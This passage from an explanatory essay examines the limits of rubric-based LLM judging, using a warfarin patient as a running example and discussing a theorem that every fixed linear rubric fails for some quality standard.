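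The researchers created the quality levels by changing the prompt, so the intended order isn't an independent measure of legal quality. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, but the prompts may have changed things that the rubrics didn't cover. *SoK* also cites a study of US law exams in which an LLM that compared answers using a rubric did no better than one that scored each answer separately. The advantage of comparison may therefore depend on the task and the rubric.

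Comparing replies doesn't provide a specification either. It can show that one reply to Ms A is better than another, but both might tell her to stop taking warfarin. It also gives the clinic no written conditions to inspect or correct.

### A theorem about fixed rubrics

Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, prove that every fixed rubric fails for some standard of quality. They treat the true quality R and the criteria c₁ to cₙ as numerical functions of a question and an answer. For any finite set of criteria, there is an R that varies between answers but has zero correlation with every score of the form:

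*α₁c₁ + … + αₙcₙ + β.*

For some R, the best prediction from any score built on the rubric's n criteria is a constant, so the rubric is useless for predicting R. The proof treats functions as vectors. The criteria and the constants span a space with at most n + 1 dimensions, and the space of all functions on a large enough set of questions and answers has more dimensions than that. One can therefore choose an R at right angles to everything the rubric can express.

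A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply about Ms A's nosebleeds may tell her to phone the clinic today (c₁) or to wait for Friday's retest (c₂), and that either is acceptable alone. A reply that does neither leaves her without a plan, and one that does both contradicts itself. If the four combinations are equally common, the figures are:

| Phone today (c₁) | Wait for Friday (c₂) | Quality (R) |
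|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Replies that meet c₁ have an average quality of 0.5, and so do replies that don't. The same is true of c₂, so no choice of weights helps. But c₁ and c₂ together determine R completely. The rubric fails here because it adds the two criteria up. One new criterion, "gives exactly one of these instructions", would fix it.

The R in the theorem depends on the rubric, so the theorem doesn't show that there is a single standard for which every rubric fails. For any particular R, a rubric with R as its only criterion would work perfectly, although nobody may know how to write that criterion down. The theorem also doesn't show that R resembles anything people value. For a long rubric, R could be an arbitrary pattern that no reader would recognize as quality.

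In their survey, Chen and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that the probability of a fixed rubric matching the true standard approaches zero as tasks become more varied. The theorem can't establish this, because it assigns no probabilities to standards. Gupta and colleagues themselves present the theorem as an insight into how fixed criteria fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in practice.

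Gupta and colleagues recommend having an LLM write new criteria for each question. That may be good advice, but the theorem applies to those rubrics too. If the LLM always writes five criteria, the score on each is a function of the question and the answer. These five functions are a fixed finite set, so some R defeats them as well. Experiments support the advice better than the theorem does. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each question worked better as a reward than a generic list with items such as "response is concise".

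### Criteria without a guarantee

Ms A's rubric resembles the specification for sorting a list, since both set out separate written conditions that a correct output must meet. This is an advantage over asking whether a reply is good, because a doctor can object to a criterion, add one, or see which one a reply failed.

A program can also decide whether a list meets each condition of the sorting specification, and any list that meets both conditions is correct. Neither is true of the rubric. A better judge would give more reliable verdicts on the five criteria, but the rubric would still lack the rule about stopping warfarin. Adding that rule would not settle whether "can interact with warfarin" counts as a warning.

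The clinic can still withhold a reply for some failures, such as not warning Ms A about ibuprofen, whatever the reply's total score. But a score of 20/20 is not enough reason to send a reply.
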